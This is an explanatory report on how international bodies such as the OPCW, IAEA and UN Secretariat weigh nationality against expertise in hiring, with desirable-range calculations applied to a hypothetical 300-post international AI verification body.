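# Nationality and expertise in staffing international AI safety bodies

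## Why nationality counts when international bodies hire

International organisations such as the United Nations employ their own staff, who answer to the organisation and not to their home countries. Under their founding treaties, these organisations should hire the most competent people and also recruit from as many member states as possible. Often one candidate meets both aims. When none does, the organisation can hire a weaker specialist to improve its geographical distribution (the spread of its staff across member states' nationalities), or hire the stronger one and disappoint governments that fund it. An international body that tests artificial intelligence (AI) models or checks whether states keep an agreement about AI would face the same choice.

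In spring 2026 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which polices the worldwide ban on chemical weapons, needed a head of verification. The head oversees the choice of sites to inspect, reviews what the inspectors bring back and manages the archive of members' confidential declarations. The vacancy notice, the OPCW's *Director, Verification (D-2) (Re-opened)*, asked for at least fifteen years of experience in fields such as chemical disarmament, the chemical industry or security policy, a substantial part of it at senior level. The OPCW had already advertised the post once, and it re-opened the search "to expand the pool of candidates". It also let former staff apply, although its rules normally end a professional's employment after seven years. The notice doesn't give the number of first-round applicants, so the OPCW may have had too few good candidates, too few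 nationalities among them, or both.

Member governments had allowed this kind of rehiring in March 2025. In their decision, OPCW (2025), they justified it as a way to enlarge the pool of qualified people and required the Director-General to report every year on how it affects geographical recruitment. The worry is that a post given to a former employee cannot go to someone from a country with no staff there. At the OPCW's annual conference later that year, Bangladesh (2025) complained that its region held too few professional posts and called this "a question of fairness". India made a similar appeal in *Agenda Item 16, Subitem 16(e)* (2025), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a call for the OPCW to carry out its existing plan on geographical representation.

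### Three organisations and three kinds of work

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which is based in The Hague. OPCW inspectors monitor the destruction of chemical weapons and visit ordinary chemical plants. Member states have budgeted for 241 of these plant inspections in 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*.

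The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 in Vienna, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and runs "safeguards", which are checks meant to keep nuclear material out of weapons. In June 2025 it had 180 member states and 1,136 regular professional staff, according to its *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025).

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies set up in 1988, reports on the state of climate research but does no research or inspections of its own. Hundreds of scientists with jobs elsewhere write the reports without pay from the IPCC, and governments approve the summaries line by line.

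These organisations need different people because they do different work. A permanent secretariat handles day-to-day work such as preparing budgets, processing declarations and advising member governments, so it needs people who stay long enough to know the issues in detail. An inspectorate sends people into other countries' facilities, so it needs staff who have hands-on technical skill and, just as importantly, whom the inspected country will admit. An assessment panel brings together outside experts for a limited task, usually a report. Scientific standing matters most there, and governments tend to look more at the make-up of the whole group than at any one member.

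Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention creates a Technical Secretariat, with the Inspectorate as one of its units, and a Scientific Advisory Board of independent experts within the same organisation. The rules for hiring staff mention geography, but the paragraph on the board has no geographical clause. It requires the Director-General to choose members for their expertise and to consult the member states.

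Disputes over nationality are harder to settle for staff than for delegates, because staff are supposed to speak for no government. The Chemical Weapons Convention divides the 41 seats on the OPCW's Executive Council among regions, and some go as a rule to the countries with the largest chemical industries. The delegates in those seats openly speak for their governments.

### The paramount-consideration clause

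All of this hiring follows a formula from the 1945 *UN Charter*. Article 101(3) makes efficiency, competence and integrity "the paramount consideration" in employing staff, and then requires "due regard" to recruiting "on as wide a geographical basis as possible". Many later treaties contain modified versions of this clause, including the IAEA's Statute (Article VII.D) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (Article VIII, paragraph 44).

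| | UN Charter, Art. 101(3) | IAEA Statute, Art. VII.D | Chemical Weapons Convention, Art. VIII(44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comes first | "efficiency, competence, and integrity" | "efficiency, technical competence, and integrity" | "efficiency, competence and integrity" |
| Wide geographical recruitment | due regard | due regard, "subject to" the paramount consideration | due regard |
| Members' contributions to the organisation | no mention | due regard | no mention |
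| Citizenship | no rule | no rule | only citizens of member states may serve |

"Due regard" requires the organisation to consider geography but doesn't specify how much weight to give it. On a strict reading, nationality only breaks ties between equally good candidates. On a looser reading, an organisation may also search longer in countries that have few staff, or hold a vacancy open until their nationals have applied, so long as it still appoints someone who meets the highest standard. The IAEA's phrase "subject to this consideration" fits the strict reading best. But the other treaties also rank merit above geography by calling it "paramount", so the difference is probably only in emphasis.

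The clause does restrain governments in practice. In 2023 a working group of OPCW members, chaired by Chile's ambassador, Jaime Moscoso Valenzuela, met five times to discuss how to recruit staff from a wider range of countries. In his *Report by the Chairperson of the Working Group on Geographical Representation* (OPCW, 2023), Moscoso Valenzuela wrote that he had worked "in strict conformity" with paragraph 44. The resulting plan consists of outreach, a trust fund for junior candidates from underrepresented regions, a 20% rise in the interns' stipend, and attention to geography at each step of recruitment. The chair's summary lists no reserved posts. Governments that wanted more of their nationals on staff got help competing for jobs, which is about as much as the looser reading of the clause allows.

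The staffing clause in the IAEA's Statute mentions members' financial contributions and the one in the UN Charter does not, but this difference predicts less about practice than one might expect. The UN counts contributions when it calculates each member's desirable range, the range of posts within which it considers a state adequately represented. The IAEA told its members in 1995 that it had no "quotas" or "desirable ranges".

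### The ban on instructions

Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids staff to seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority. It also commits every member state not to try to influence them in their work. The IAEA's Statute and the Chemical Weapons Convention contain both rules, and the IAEA's Statute adds that staff may not disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information that they learn on the job.

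The UN Charter's drafters evidently thought an official's nationality would matter even if everyone obeyed Article 100, since they put the geographical clause in the next article. The United Nations' *Assessment of the system of desirable ranges* (2018) recounts one explanation from a 1947 General Assembly resolution, which said the Secretariat should avoid "undue predominance of national practices". Even a loyal official who follows no outside instructions can bring along one country's habits of drafting, managing and judging evidence.

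### What governments want from having their nationals inside

The nationalities of a body's staff affect whether governments trust its findings. If inspectors report that a country has kept a forbidden chemical, and all of them come from that country's rivals, the accused government will call the finding political. Most other governments cannot redo the chemistry to check, but they will find the accusation harder to believe if the team is mixed. A mixed team thus helps protect the body's legitimacy, which is acceptance by governments and the public that it has the right to make its findings and that they deserve weight. Legitimacy also depends on competence, because a perfectly balanced team that contaminates its samples will lose the argument too, so competence and a wide spread of staff partly serve the same end. Bangladesh went further and told the OPCW conference that a better-balanced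 Secretariat would "certainly" work more effectively, but offered no evidence.

Nationality matters partly because officials in these organisations see information that governments and companies hide from each other, such as the layout of a plant or the contents of a declaration. A government may hope to learn from its nationals on staff how the organisation reaches its judgements, and may also fear that a rival's nationals will pass its secrets to their own government. The secrecy rule in the IAEA's Statute suggests that the drafters took this risk seriously, though it does not show that leaks are common.

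**Influence.** Staff prepare the options governments choose from, and a head of verification helps decide which sites inspectors visit. Senior posts are therefore worth more to a government than junior ones. IAEA members have asked their Director General to recruit more people from developing countries "particularly at the senior and policy-making levels". In June 2025 developing countries supplied 18 of the Agency's senior staff, or 32.7%. The Agency then had six Deputy Directors General, one each from China, France, Italy, Morocco, Russia and the United States. Merit could explain some of this list, since countries with large nuclear industries train many nuclear managers, but the people who drew it up very probably considered nationality too.

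Member states pay for these organisations, and the larger contributors expect to see their nationals employed. The IAEA compares each region's staff with its share of contributions to the regular budget. By that measure, the Far East was 52 people short in June 2025 and North America was 31 short, even though the 98 Americans were the largest national group in the Agency. Japan, one of the biggest contributors, had 21 professionals there, while Austria, which hosts the headquarters, had 62. Of the 180 member states, 72 had no national in a regular professional post. "Fair representation" therefore means different things to different governments. A poor country with no officials and a rich one with 98 can both complain, and they are competing for the same posts.

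### How expertise can suffer

The most obvious drawback of hiring by nationality is a smaller pool of candidates. Suppose forty people in the world could do a certain job well and would accept it, and four of them are citizens of underrepresented states (those with fewer nationals on staff than their share requires). If talent doesn't depend on nationality, a body that insists on hiring one of the four has a one-in-ten chance of getting the best of the forty. It would lose much less in candidate quality if it preferred the four only when the shortlist was close. The loss therefore depends on how strict the preference is and how many specialists exist to begin with.

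Some jobs have few qualified candidates. The OPCW, in its notice for an *Inspector (P-3)*, asks munitions specialists for a background in chemical weapons, chemical defence or munitions, with five to eleven years of experience depending on their degree. They must also pass a fitness and heat-tolerance test for work in a fully enclosed protective suit. People mostly acquire such a background in armed forces, police units and weapons-destruction programmes, and many countries have few places to acquire it.

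Political nominees are another danger. A government that regards a post as its own may nominate a diplomat or a loyal official, and the organisation may accept that person to avoid a dispute. No organisation records a hire as political, so the problem is hard to measure. Job descriptions can allow such appointments. The notice for the OPCW's head of verification accepts a degree in international relations and fifteen years in foreign policy, so a career diplomat who had never worked in a laboratory or a chemical plant could meet the essential requirements. This is a reasonable choice in some respects, because the job includes a great deal of negotiation with governments and the director can rely on chemists, but the director must also "serve as a technical expert" to member states.

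Distrust can also exclude the people who know most. Experience with chemical or nuclear weapons is found largely in countries that have built them or prepared to defend against them, and other governments least want nationals of those countries near their secrets. Without questioning anyone's competence, a government can refuse a particular inspector or quietly object to a candidate for a sensitive post, and the organisation then has to work with whoever remains.

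### What exists for AI at the end of 2026

AI evaluation means testing what an AI model can do and how it behaves, for example whether it can help someone break into a computer network. Governments have begun to organise this testing within their own countries. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes one example, a US executive order that directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release.

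AI verification means checking whether a state or company is keeping to an agreement about AI. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), proposed an international body that could eventually commit to verification methods for enforcing safety rules inside each country. Unlike an evaluator, who can often rely on the developer's cooperation, a verifier has to allow for the possibility that the party being checked is hiding something. A verifier's position is therefore much closer to that of an OPCW or IAEA inspector, including the problems that an inspector's nationality can cause.

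No worldwide AI body has inspectors yet. A UN scientific panel writes assessments, and national testing institutes cooperate through a network launched as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In July 2026, 29 countries including China and Russia signed the founding agreement of a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists cooperation and governance among the organization's aims, but not inspections. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking governments to agree on a framework for AI risks within a year and to put independent oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

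The governments most willing to create an inspecting body are not the ones with the most AI specialists. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The United States and China did not join them (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia*, 2026). That same week the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). The Chemical Weapons Convention allows the OPCW to hire only citizens of member countries, which excludes few people because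 nearly every country belongs. If the 21 countries founded an AI body by themselves and copied that rule, it could hire American and Chinese specialists only if they were also citizens of a member country.

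## How national shares of posts are calculated

Since 1948, the UN Secretariat, the staff who work under the Secretary-General, has applied "due regard" for geography by setting a desirable range for the number of staff from each member state. Recruiters use the ranges to guide where they look for candidates, but the ranges do not reserve posts for any country. A state is underrepresented if it falls below its range, overrepresented if it exceeds it, and unrepresented if it has no nationals on staff. Several other organisations have borrowed the formula for these ranges, so the founders of an AI body would probably use it too, although it works badly for a small staff.

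### From the base figure to the range

The calculation starts with the geographical posts, meaning the posts that count towards a state's range. These are professional and senior jobs paid for from the regular budget, to which every member must contribute. On 30 November 2024 there were 5,127 of them, according to the United Nations' *Composition of the Secretariat* (2025), a report by the General Assembly's budget advisers. The UN rounds this down to the nearest hundred to get its base figure, 5,100, and divides it in three:

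- 40% equally among the 193 members
- 55% in proportion to each member's share of the regular budget
- 5% in proportion to population

A country's three portions add up to its midpoint, and the range normally extends 15% either side.

The United States, for example, gets 10.6 posts from the equal portion, which divides 2,040 posts evenly among members. It pays 22% of the budget, so it gets 617 of the 2,805 posts in the contribution portion. It has about 4% of the world's population, so it gets 11 of the 255 population posts. The midpoint is therefore about 638, and 15% either way gives 543 to 734, which matches the official range. Nearly all of the midpoint comes from the budget contribution, since each percentage point of the budget is worth 28 posts.

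A 15% margin is too tight for small countries. A state with a midpoint of 10.6 posts would have a range of only 9 to 12, and two resignations could push it below that range. The General Assembly therefore set a minimum margin of 4.8 posts either way, and an upper limit of at least 14 posts, when it adopted the formula in 1987. The United Nations explained the 4.8 figure in its 2018 assessment. With 2,700 posts and 159 members, the equal share was 6.8 posts. An earlier resolution had set the lowest limit at 2 posts, and the difference is 4.8. The same arithmetic gives an upper limit of about 12, but the Assembly chose 14.

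These fixed numbers became outdated as the UN added posts. By 2017 the equal share had grown to 7.5, and the lower limit for the smallest states had risen from 2 to 3. In a 2023 resolution, the Assembly told the Secretary-General to recalculate the limits every year (United Nations, *Gestión de los recursos humanos*, 2023, Spanish text). The ranges published since then fit a minimum margin of about 8.6, which is again the equal share minus 2. For example, Kenya's midpoint is roughly 13, and its official range is 5 to 22. The old margin would have given it 8 to 18.

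### The argument over the weights

Until 1962 only budget contributions counted. Decolonisation then brought in many new members, most of which paid little, and the Assembly added membership and population to the formula. It changed the weights several times over the next 25 years. In 1986 it asked for the weights of membership and contributions to move towards "parity". In 1987 it compromised on 40% for membership and 55% for contributions, and these weights have applied since 1988.

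Governments have reconsidered the formula repeatedly without changing it. A working group gave up in 1993 without agreeing on any conclusions. In 2004 the Secretary-General proposed a fourth factor for states that send troops to peacekeeping missions, but it wasn't adopted. The United Nations laid out sixteen options in 2018, some of which would swap the current weights, sharing 55% of posts equally and 40% by contribution. On a base of 5,100 posts, that would cut the American midpoint from 638 to about 474 and give every member four more posts as its equal share. The deadlock isn't surprising, because small states outnumber large contributors in the Assembly, but the large contributors fund the posts.

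The debate since then has been about which posts count. The 2023 resolution left the weights unchanged but added posts in peacekeeping operations and special political missions to the count, and it ordered a review of the system every five years. In February 2026 the budget advisers urged the Secretary-General to consult governments early about adding more, according to UN Transcripts' *Fifth Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2026). The United States has taken the other side, and in 2025 its delegation promised to defend desirable ranges against what it called a "vague, discriminatory and deeply flawed concept of equitable geographic representation", according to the United Nations' press service. The US position is understandable given the numbers, because desirable ranges favour countries that contribute more, whereas by a simple headcount of the whole Secretariat, 35.7% of staff came from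 African states at the end of 2023.

### Who is above and below

The United Nations published these figures for 31 October 2024:

| State | Staff who count | Desirable range | Distance from range |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 152 | 413–558 | 261 short |
| Japan | 84 | 204–276 | 120 short |
| United States | 435 | 543–734 | 108 short |
| Saudi Arabia | 5 | 36–54 | 31 short |
| Spain | 111 | 61–83 | 28 over |
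| Italy | 161 | 87–117 | 44 over |
| Kenya | 88 | 5–22 | 66 over |

The United States is below its target even though it has far more staff than any other country in the table. The same thing happens elsewhere in the UN system. In 2024, the US Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported that Americans were below target at all five UN organisations it compared, in every year from 2015 to 2021. Yet Americans were the largest nationality at four of the five, according to Government Executive's *New analysis shows U.S. staff are underrepresented at the UN* (2024), because the United States also had the highest target at each.

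The overall count seems more encouraging. The number of states within range rose from 103 at the end of 2023 to 122 on 30 November 2024, after hardly changing for five years. A newer report by the Secretary-General, published in Russian as *Состав Секретариата* (United Nations, 2025), lists 123 states within range, 31 underrepresented, 17 unrepresented and 22 overrepresented on 31 December 2024.

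On 1 January 2024 the UN started counting 1,289 more posts, an increase of about a third. The number of staff who counted rose from 3,154 to 3,901 by the end of that month, then only to 3,914 by the end of the year, so little of the rise came from hiring. Andorra stopped being unrepresented because one Andorran already worked in a political mission whose posts now counted. Outside recruitment to geographical posts fell by 18.8% in 2024, to 104 people, because the UN was short of cash and had restricted hiring.

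The recalculated limits also helped. Dominica had no staff in either year, but the number it needed to reach its range fell from three at the end of 2023 to two a year later. Chad, Liberia and Mozambique had each been one person short and were now within range. The upper limits for Kenya and other overrepresented states rose with the base figure, which brought some of those states within range without anyone leaving.

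The same change increased the calculated shortfalls of the big contributors. From the end of 2023 to the end of 2024, China's shortfall grew from 171 to 258, Japan's from 86 to 122 and the United States' from 26 to 113. The formula implies that the number of American staff rose from about 378 to 430 that year, but the lower limit of the US range rose more, from about 404 to 543. Germany, Indonesia, Singapore, South Korea and Thailand also fell below their ranges.

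The states' shortfalls in the United Nations' tables add up to 459 people at the end of 2023 and 654 a year later. The total grew by more than 40% in the same year that the number of states within range rose by 20. China, Japan and the United States account for three quarters of the 2024 total. A count of states gives Dominica's shortfall of two officials the same weight as China's 258, so a government that wants to know how far the Secretariat is from its own targets should look at both the count and the total shortfall.

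Vacancies also distort the results, because the UN calculates the ranges from all posts, filled or empty. At the end of 2024, 906 geographical posts were vacant, nearly 18% of the total. Only 4,060 people counted towards the ranges, including 146 who had entered through the UN's programme for young professionals and worked in other posts. If the UN had shared out those 4,060 people exactly in proportion to the midpoints, the United States would have had about 508, still below its lower limit of 543. Roughly a third of the American shortfall therefore came from vacancies rather than from the UN's choice of recruits. However, the UN could in principle have brought every state up to its range by filling 654 of the 906 vacancies, if it had had the money and suitable candidates.

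These shares had barely changed a year later. On 31 December 2025, 65% of member states were within range, 12% were over, 13% were under and 10% had nobody, according to *Recruitment, equitable geographical distribution and gender parity* (2026) by UN-Habitat, the UN's programme for cities and housing. The ranges are changing again. China's share of the budget rose from about 15% to 20% in 2025, which raises its range. But the 2026 budget cuts staff posts by almost 19%, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*, and the smaller base figure lowers every country's midpoint.

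### Posts that do not count

At the end of 2024 the Secretariat had 35,231 staff, of whom 4,060, fewer than one in eight, counted under the formula. The formula leaves out locally recruited support staff, temporary staff and everyone paid from voluntary donations. Most UN organisations make similar exceptions. Bouayad-Agha and Hernández (1996), two inspectors who audited the whole UN system, found in *Comparison of Methods of Calculating Equitable Geographical Distribution within the United Nations* that geographical distribution applied to less than 20% of occupied posts. The World Health Organization (WHO) was the only body they compared that also counted posts funded by donations.

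The UN exempts its interpreters and translators, although these are highly skilled, international, permanent jobs that would otherwise count. It kept this exemption in 2023, when it extended the system to nearly all other posts in the regular budget. It fills language posts through competitive examinations open to all nationalities, however many staff a country already has. The usual argument is that the necessary skills are spread unevenly across countries. A section that translates into Russian will employ mostly people who grew up speaking Russian, and if they all counted, a few countries would exceed their ranges without gaining any influence over policy.

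An exemption lets the organisation hire for that function on test results alone. It also keeps those employees from counting towards their country's range, so a government can have many nationals in exempt jobs and still complain, correctly under the rules, that it is underrepresented. Most governments accept this for translators because translators decide very little. They would be less willing to accept it if the exempt staff wrote the findings.

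### Regions instead of countries

The IAEA has no official ranges, but Bouayad-Agha and Hernández found that it informally calculated what each member's quota would be if only budget contributions counted. GAO also listed a target for Americans at the IAEA, given as a single number rather than a range.

The IAEA gives figures by region in its report to members. On 1 June 2025, Western Europe supplied 33.1% of the regular professional staff, Eastern Europe 17.3%, Africa 11.5%, North America 11.0% and the Far East 8%.

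The shortfalls that the Agency reports for the Far East (52 people) and North America (31) are hard to reproduce. The United States and Canada had 127 staff, so a shortfall of 31 implies a fair share of 158, or 14% of the staff. But according to GAO, the United States alone paid $105 million of a regular budget of about $418 million in 2022, or about a quarter. A quarter of the Agency's 1,136 professionals is 284, nearly three times the 98 Americans employed. The Agency must be adjusting the budget shares, but its report does not explain how. The UN's method has a real advantage here, because a government that disputes its range can recalculate it with simple arithmetic.

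Regional totals also hide differences between neighbours. Western Europe isn't among the underrepresented regions, yet Norway had one professional at the Agency and Switzerland had two, against 69 from France, 61 from the United Kingdom and 62 from Austria. Austria's number is surely high in large part because the headquarters is in Vienna, where Austrians can take a job without moving abroad. Kenya, which hosts the UN's main African office, probably benefits in the same way. At UN-Habitat, which is based there, Africans make up half of the 343 staff across all grades. Where a body is based may affect its mix of nationalities as much as changing the formula would.

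A plain headcount also ignores rank. In 1996 the UN's food agency, the FAO, gave each post points by grade, from 1 for the most junior professional to 15 for a deputy director-general. On that scale, the Americans on the IAEA's 2025 staff list have 629 points and the Austrians 282. The United States has 1.6 times as many staff as Austria but 2.2 times as many points, because 32 of the 98 Americans hold senior professional or management grades, compared with 3 of the 62 Austrians. Governments compete hardest for senior posts, so points probably reflect what they care about better than a headcount does.

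### The formula applied to a 300-post AI body

A hypothetical AI body has 300 geographical posts, includes all 193 UN members and uses the UN's 2025–2027 budget shares, under which the United States pays 22% and China about 20%.

| | Equal share | By contribution | By population | Midpoint | 15% either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.6 | 36.3 | 0.6 | 37.5 | 32–43 |
| China | 0.6 | 33.0 | 2.6 | 36.2 | 31–42 |
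| A very small state | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.5–0.7 |

The results look sensible for the two largest payers, which together would supply about a quarter of the staff. The result is absurd for a very small state, because its range of 0.5 to 0.7 officials contains no whole number, so the state could never be within it.

The fixed minimums from 1987 make the problem worse. With a margin of 4.8 posts, a small state's lower limit would be below zero, and only a few large contributors could ever fall short of theirs. With an upper limit of 14, Tuvalu could fill almost 5% of the body's 300 posts and still count as properly represented. Twenty-one small states with 14 officials each would hold 294 of the posts, and all would be within range. Recalculating the margin as the equal share minus 2, the rule that fits the UN's recent ranges, would not help, because the equal share is only 0.6 and the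 margin would be negative.

The obvious fix is to convert the fixed numbers into percentages of total posts. WHO had done this by 1996, using a minimum margin of 0.1778% and an upper limit of at least 0.51852%. These are 4.8 and 14 divided by the UN's original 2,700 posts. In a 300-post body they come to 0.5 and 1.6 posts, and a very small state's range becomes 0 to 2 after rounding. That is workable, although a state with a lower limit of zero has no numerical claim to a post.

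WHO avoided this by never letting the lower limit drop below one. The AI body would have too few posts to do the same. The American and Chinese lower limits would take 63 posts, and one each for the other 191 members would bring the total to 254. That would leave only 46 additional posts for Japan, Germany and the other large contributors, and every post would have to be filled all the time.

Bouayad-Agha and Hernández were more optimistic about small bodies. They concluded that the system was "viable" with relatively few posts, citing the UN's industrial development agency, which applied the formula to 400 posts for 167 members. But the equal share there was almost exactly one post per member, and problems begin when that share falls well below one, as it does here.

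In 1994 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) had 262 geographical posts for 183 members. It gave every state a desirable level of one post plus whatever its contribution earned, but set aside only enough membership posts for two thirds of its members to be represented at once. The desirable levels therefore added up to more than the posts available, and ICAO openly accepted that a third of its members would have no staff there at any given time. In the AI body, the same method would give 129 posts for membership and 171 for contributions, with a desirable level of about 39 for the United States and 35 for China.

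Counting over several years would make that easier to accept, and the two inspectors recommended it for organisations with fewer posts than members. Over ten years, a 300-post body provides 3,000 years of employment. A very small state's share is just over six years, so one citizen working there for six of the ten years would roughly fill it. A yearly count would show the same state as either overrepresented or unrepresented in almost every year.

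The body could also count by region, as the UN's patent and copyright agency, WIPO, did with its 135 posts. WIPO split a quarter of them equally among seven regions and divided the rest by contributions, with a 10% margin. Counting by region makes the numbers large enough to be meaningful, but a region can look well staffed while some of its countries have almost no one, as at the IAEA.

Whichever rule it chose, the body should expect slow progress towards its targets. In one year of its 2022–2024 period, ICAO, which still uses desirable levels, filled only nine geographical posts with outside candidates, and three of those candidates came from states below their desirable level. A body that hires so few outsiders can't correct an imbalance quickly, so its first round of hiring would matter a great deal.

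Which states join affects the calculation more than any of these fixes. If only 40 states joined, the equal share would be three posts each, and ordinary ranges would work again. The founders would then have to recalculate the budget shares among those 40, and the result would depend on whether the United States and China had joined.

They would also have to decide whether the people who test AI models count. Suppose the body exempted 120 testers, as the UN exempts translators, and 50 of them were American. The formula would then apply to the remaining 180 posts and give the United States a midpoint of about 22. If Americans held 22 of those posts, the body would report the United States as on target, even though Americans held 72 of its 300 jobs, including more than 40% of the testing posts. The exemption might well produce better tests. But other governments would care more about the nationality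 of the testers than about that of almost any other staff, so the body would at least have to publish the exempt staff's nationalities alongside the official count.

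## Recruiting specialists: applicants, tests and pay

An organisation moves towards its geographical targets one vacancy at a time. It can consider nationality when advertising the post, screening applicants or making the final choice. How much expertise it gives up depends a great deal on when it applies this preference.

### From the notice to the appointment

The OPCW's *Annual Report on the Composition of the Technical Secretariat* (2022) describes a fairly typical hiring procedure. The Secretariat publishes a notice with minimum qualifications, and candidates apply online. A panel of staff assesses everyone who meets the minimum and lists the candidates it recommends. For professional and senior posts, the Director-General then chooses from that list. OPCW (2025) put the average time to hire at 72 working days in 2024, down from 82 in 2022.

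The IAEA publishes better figures on applicants. Between June 2023 and June 2025 it received 50,528 applications, an average of 142 for each professional vacancy. The IAEA also follows candidates from unrepresented and underrepresented states through the process:

| | Previous period | June 2023 to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 5,801 | 8,157 |
| Candidates recommended for a post | 109 | 131 |
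| Share of those recommended who got an offer | 21.1% | 41.2% |
| Offers (calculated) | 23 | 54 |

Offers to these applicants more than doubled, even though the share who reached the recommended list fell from 1.9% to 1.6%. Nearly all of the improvement came at the last step, where a manager chooses among people the Agency has already judged suitable. Senior management monitors individual appointments to make sure that applicants from developing and underrepresented states get "special attention". The increase looks like the result of that policy, though stronger finalists could explain some of it too.

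These candidates don't all come from poor or small countries, since North America is one of the underrepresented regions.

Competitive recruitment can change the make-up of a staff quickly if the leadership wants it to. The IAEA's Director General set a goal of equal numbers of women and men in professional posts, and the Agency reached it early. In the two years to June 2025, women received 148 of the 175 appointments to regular posts. People from developing countries received 81, or 46.3%, only slightly more than the 44.5% in the previous period. Budget problems delayed recruitment while 249 people left, and by June 2025, 199 of the Agency's 1,335 regular professional posts were empty.

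Even a sympathetic selection panel can do little for many countries, because so few of their nationals apply. Developing countries supplied 53.8% of applications for professional posts, or about 76 of the 142 for an average vacancy. But about 90% of the developing-country applications came from 44 of the 122 developing members. The other 78 countries together produced seven or eight applications per vacancy, or about one per country for every ten vacancies.

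The Agency's outreach mostly misses these countries. It held recruitment missions, in person or online, for 15 member states, where staff explained the application process and trained people for interviews. Because money is short, the Agency holds a mission only if the host government requests and funds it, or if it can accompany a meeting the Agency is already paying for. The 15 states included Germany, Japan, the United States and Austria, where the Agency is based, but none in Africa or Latin America. The Agency accepted every request it received, so the governments with the fewest applicants apparently didn't ask.

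Sponsored junior posts have the same bias. Sixteen governments pay for their young nationals to work at the IAEA as junior professional officers, and none of the sixteen is African or Latin American either. Developing countries are better represented in internships. They supplied 57.9% of the Agency's 311 interns, up from 48.2%.

### The OPCW's attempt to widen the pool

The OPCW's members focused on this early stage when they adopted the *Action Plan on Geographical Representation* (2023). Under its most concrete measure, if any region has supplied less than 15% of the candidates by a vacancy's deadline, the Secretariat is to extend the advertisement and alert governments.

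The OPCW has five regional groups: Africa, Asia, Eastern Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Western European and other states. For all five to reach 15%, no group can supply more than 40%. This is hard to achieve for a specialised post, so extensions may well be common. For example, the OPCW extended its search for an analyst in its special missions office until 6 September 2026. Bhutan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave Bhutanese candidates the new deadline in *Vacancy Announcement at the OPCW* (2026), but did not give the reason for the extension.

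The plan's other measures cover the later stages:

- Selection panels include people from different regional groups, and their training covers geographical representation.
- All candidates get material to prepare for "competency-based" interviews, in which they describe how they handled past situations at work. An excellent chemist who has never met this format can do badly for reasons that have nothing to do with chemistry.
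- Everyone who reaches the final interview gets feedback.
- The personnel office adds geographical considerations to the file that goes to the Director-General.

None of this obliges the Director-General to appoint anyone in particular. The OPCW recorded that the chair of the working group that drafted the plan had also tried to avoid measures that would interfere much with the Secretariat's work. The Executive Council approved the detailed programme in March 2024, in *Implementation of the Action Plan on Geographical Representation* (2024).

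Eight months later, the Director-General reported the first results. According to OPCW (2024), applications for professional posts had doubled in a year, and Africans and Latin Americans held more professional posts than ever before. The staff included about 80 nationalities, up from 74 in the February 2022 staff table. According to the Secretariat's annual report for 2024, OPCW (2025), it also took part in seven recruitment events in regions with few nationals on staff.

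This is encouraging but hard to credit to the plan. The doubling covers all regions, so it could include many extra applications from countries that already had plenty. The OPCW completed only 46 recruitments in 2024, so many of the Africans and Latin Americans on staff must have arrived before the plan took effect. At least the longer advertisements don't seem to have slowed hiring, because the average time hardly changed between 2023 and 2024.

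Another weakness of the 15% rule is that it counts regions, not countries. In February 2022, Zimbabweans held eight of the roughly 30 professional and senior posts occupied by Africans. India had 18 people on staff at all levels and Bangladesh had one, although both belong to the Asian group. A region can meet the rule through applicants from one country with a good network of former inspectors. The rule also counts candidates before anyone has assessed them, so a region can meet it with applicants who have no chance of getting the job.

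In November 2025 Bangladesh asked the OPCW to keep extending vacancies when regional participation was low. India offered to help train people in other member states, which might increase the supply of specialists more than any advertisement, though much more slowly. Interest in the plan may be fading. Nine delegations spoke about it at the 2024 conference (OPCW, 2024), but only Bangladesh and India did so a year later (OPCW, 2025).

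### Testing first and balancing afterwards

The UN's language examinations are open to all nationalities. Candidates for a translator's post translate set texts, and those who pass the written papers and an interview go on a roster from which the UN fills vacancies. The UN's Young Professionals Programme also uses an examination, but it invites applicants mainly from countries with too few nationals on the UN's staff.

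The UN uses both examinations and geographical balance to choose the experts who review national climate reports. Under the Paris Agreement, countries report regularly on their emissions and climate policies, and teams of outside experts check the reports. Governments can nominate anyone they like to a roster of experts, but nominees must complete the climate secretariat's training and pass its examinations before joining a team. The secretariat also considers the balance between developed and developing countries when choosing each team.

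The OPCW applies the same idea to laboratories. It sends samples to a network of national laboratories that have passed proficiency tests, in which they analyse samples whose contents the organisers already know. When Ukraine handed over grenade and soil samples from the front line, the Director-General picked two of these laboratories, which independently found the same riot control agent. The OPCW is now developing a test for biological toxins. In the first trial, 23 of 28 laboratories, drawn from 21 countries, got the maximum score, according to OPCW (2025). With that many successful laboratories, an organisation can consider nationality when choosing between them and still know that its choice can do the analysis.

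Testing applicants before considering nationality sets a minimum level of competence and gives the organisation evidence to show a government whose candidate it turned down. How useful that minimum is depends on the pass mark. If nearly everyone passes, the test excludes only the weakest applicants, and choosing among the rest by nationality can still mean passing over much stronger candidates. Governments may also argue about who writes the questions and in which language.

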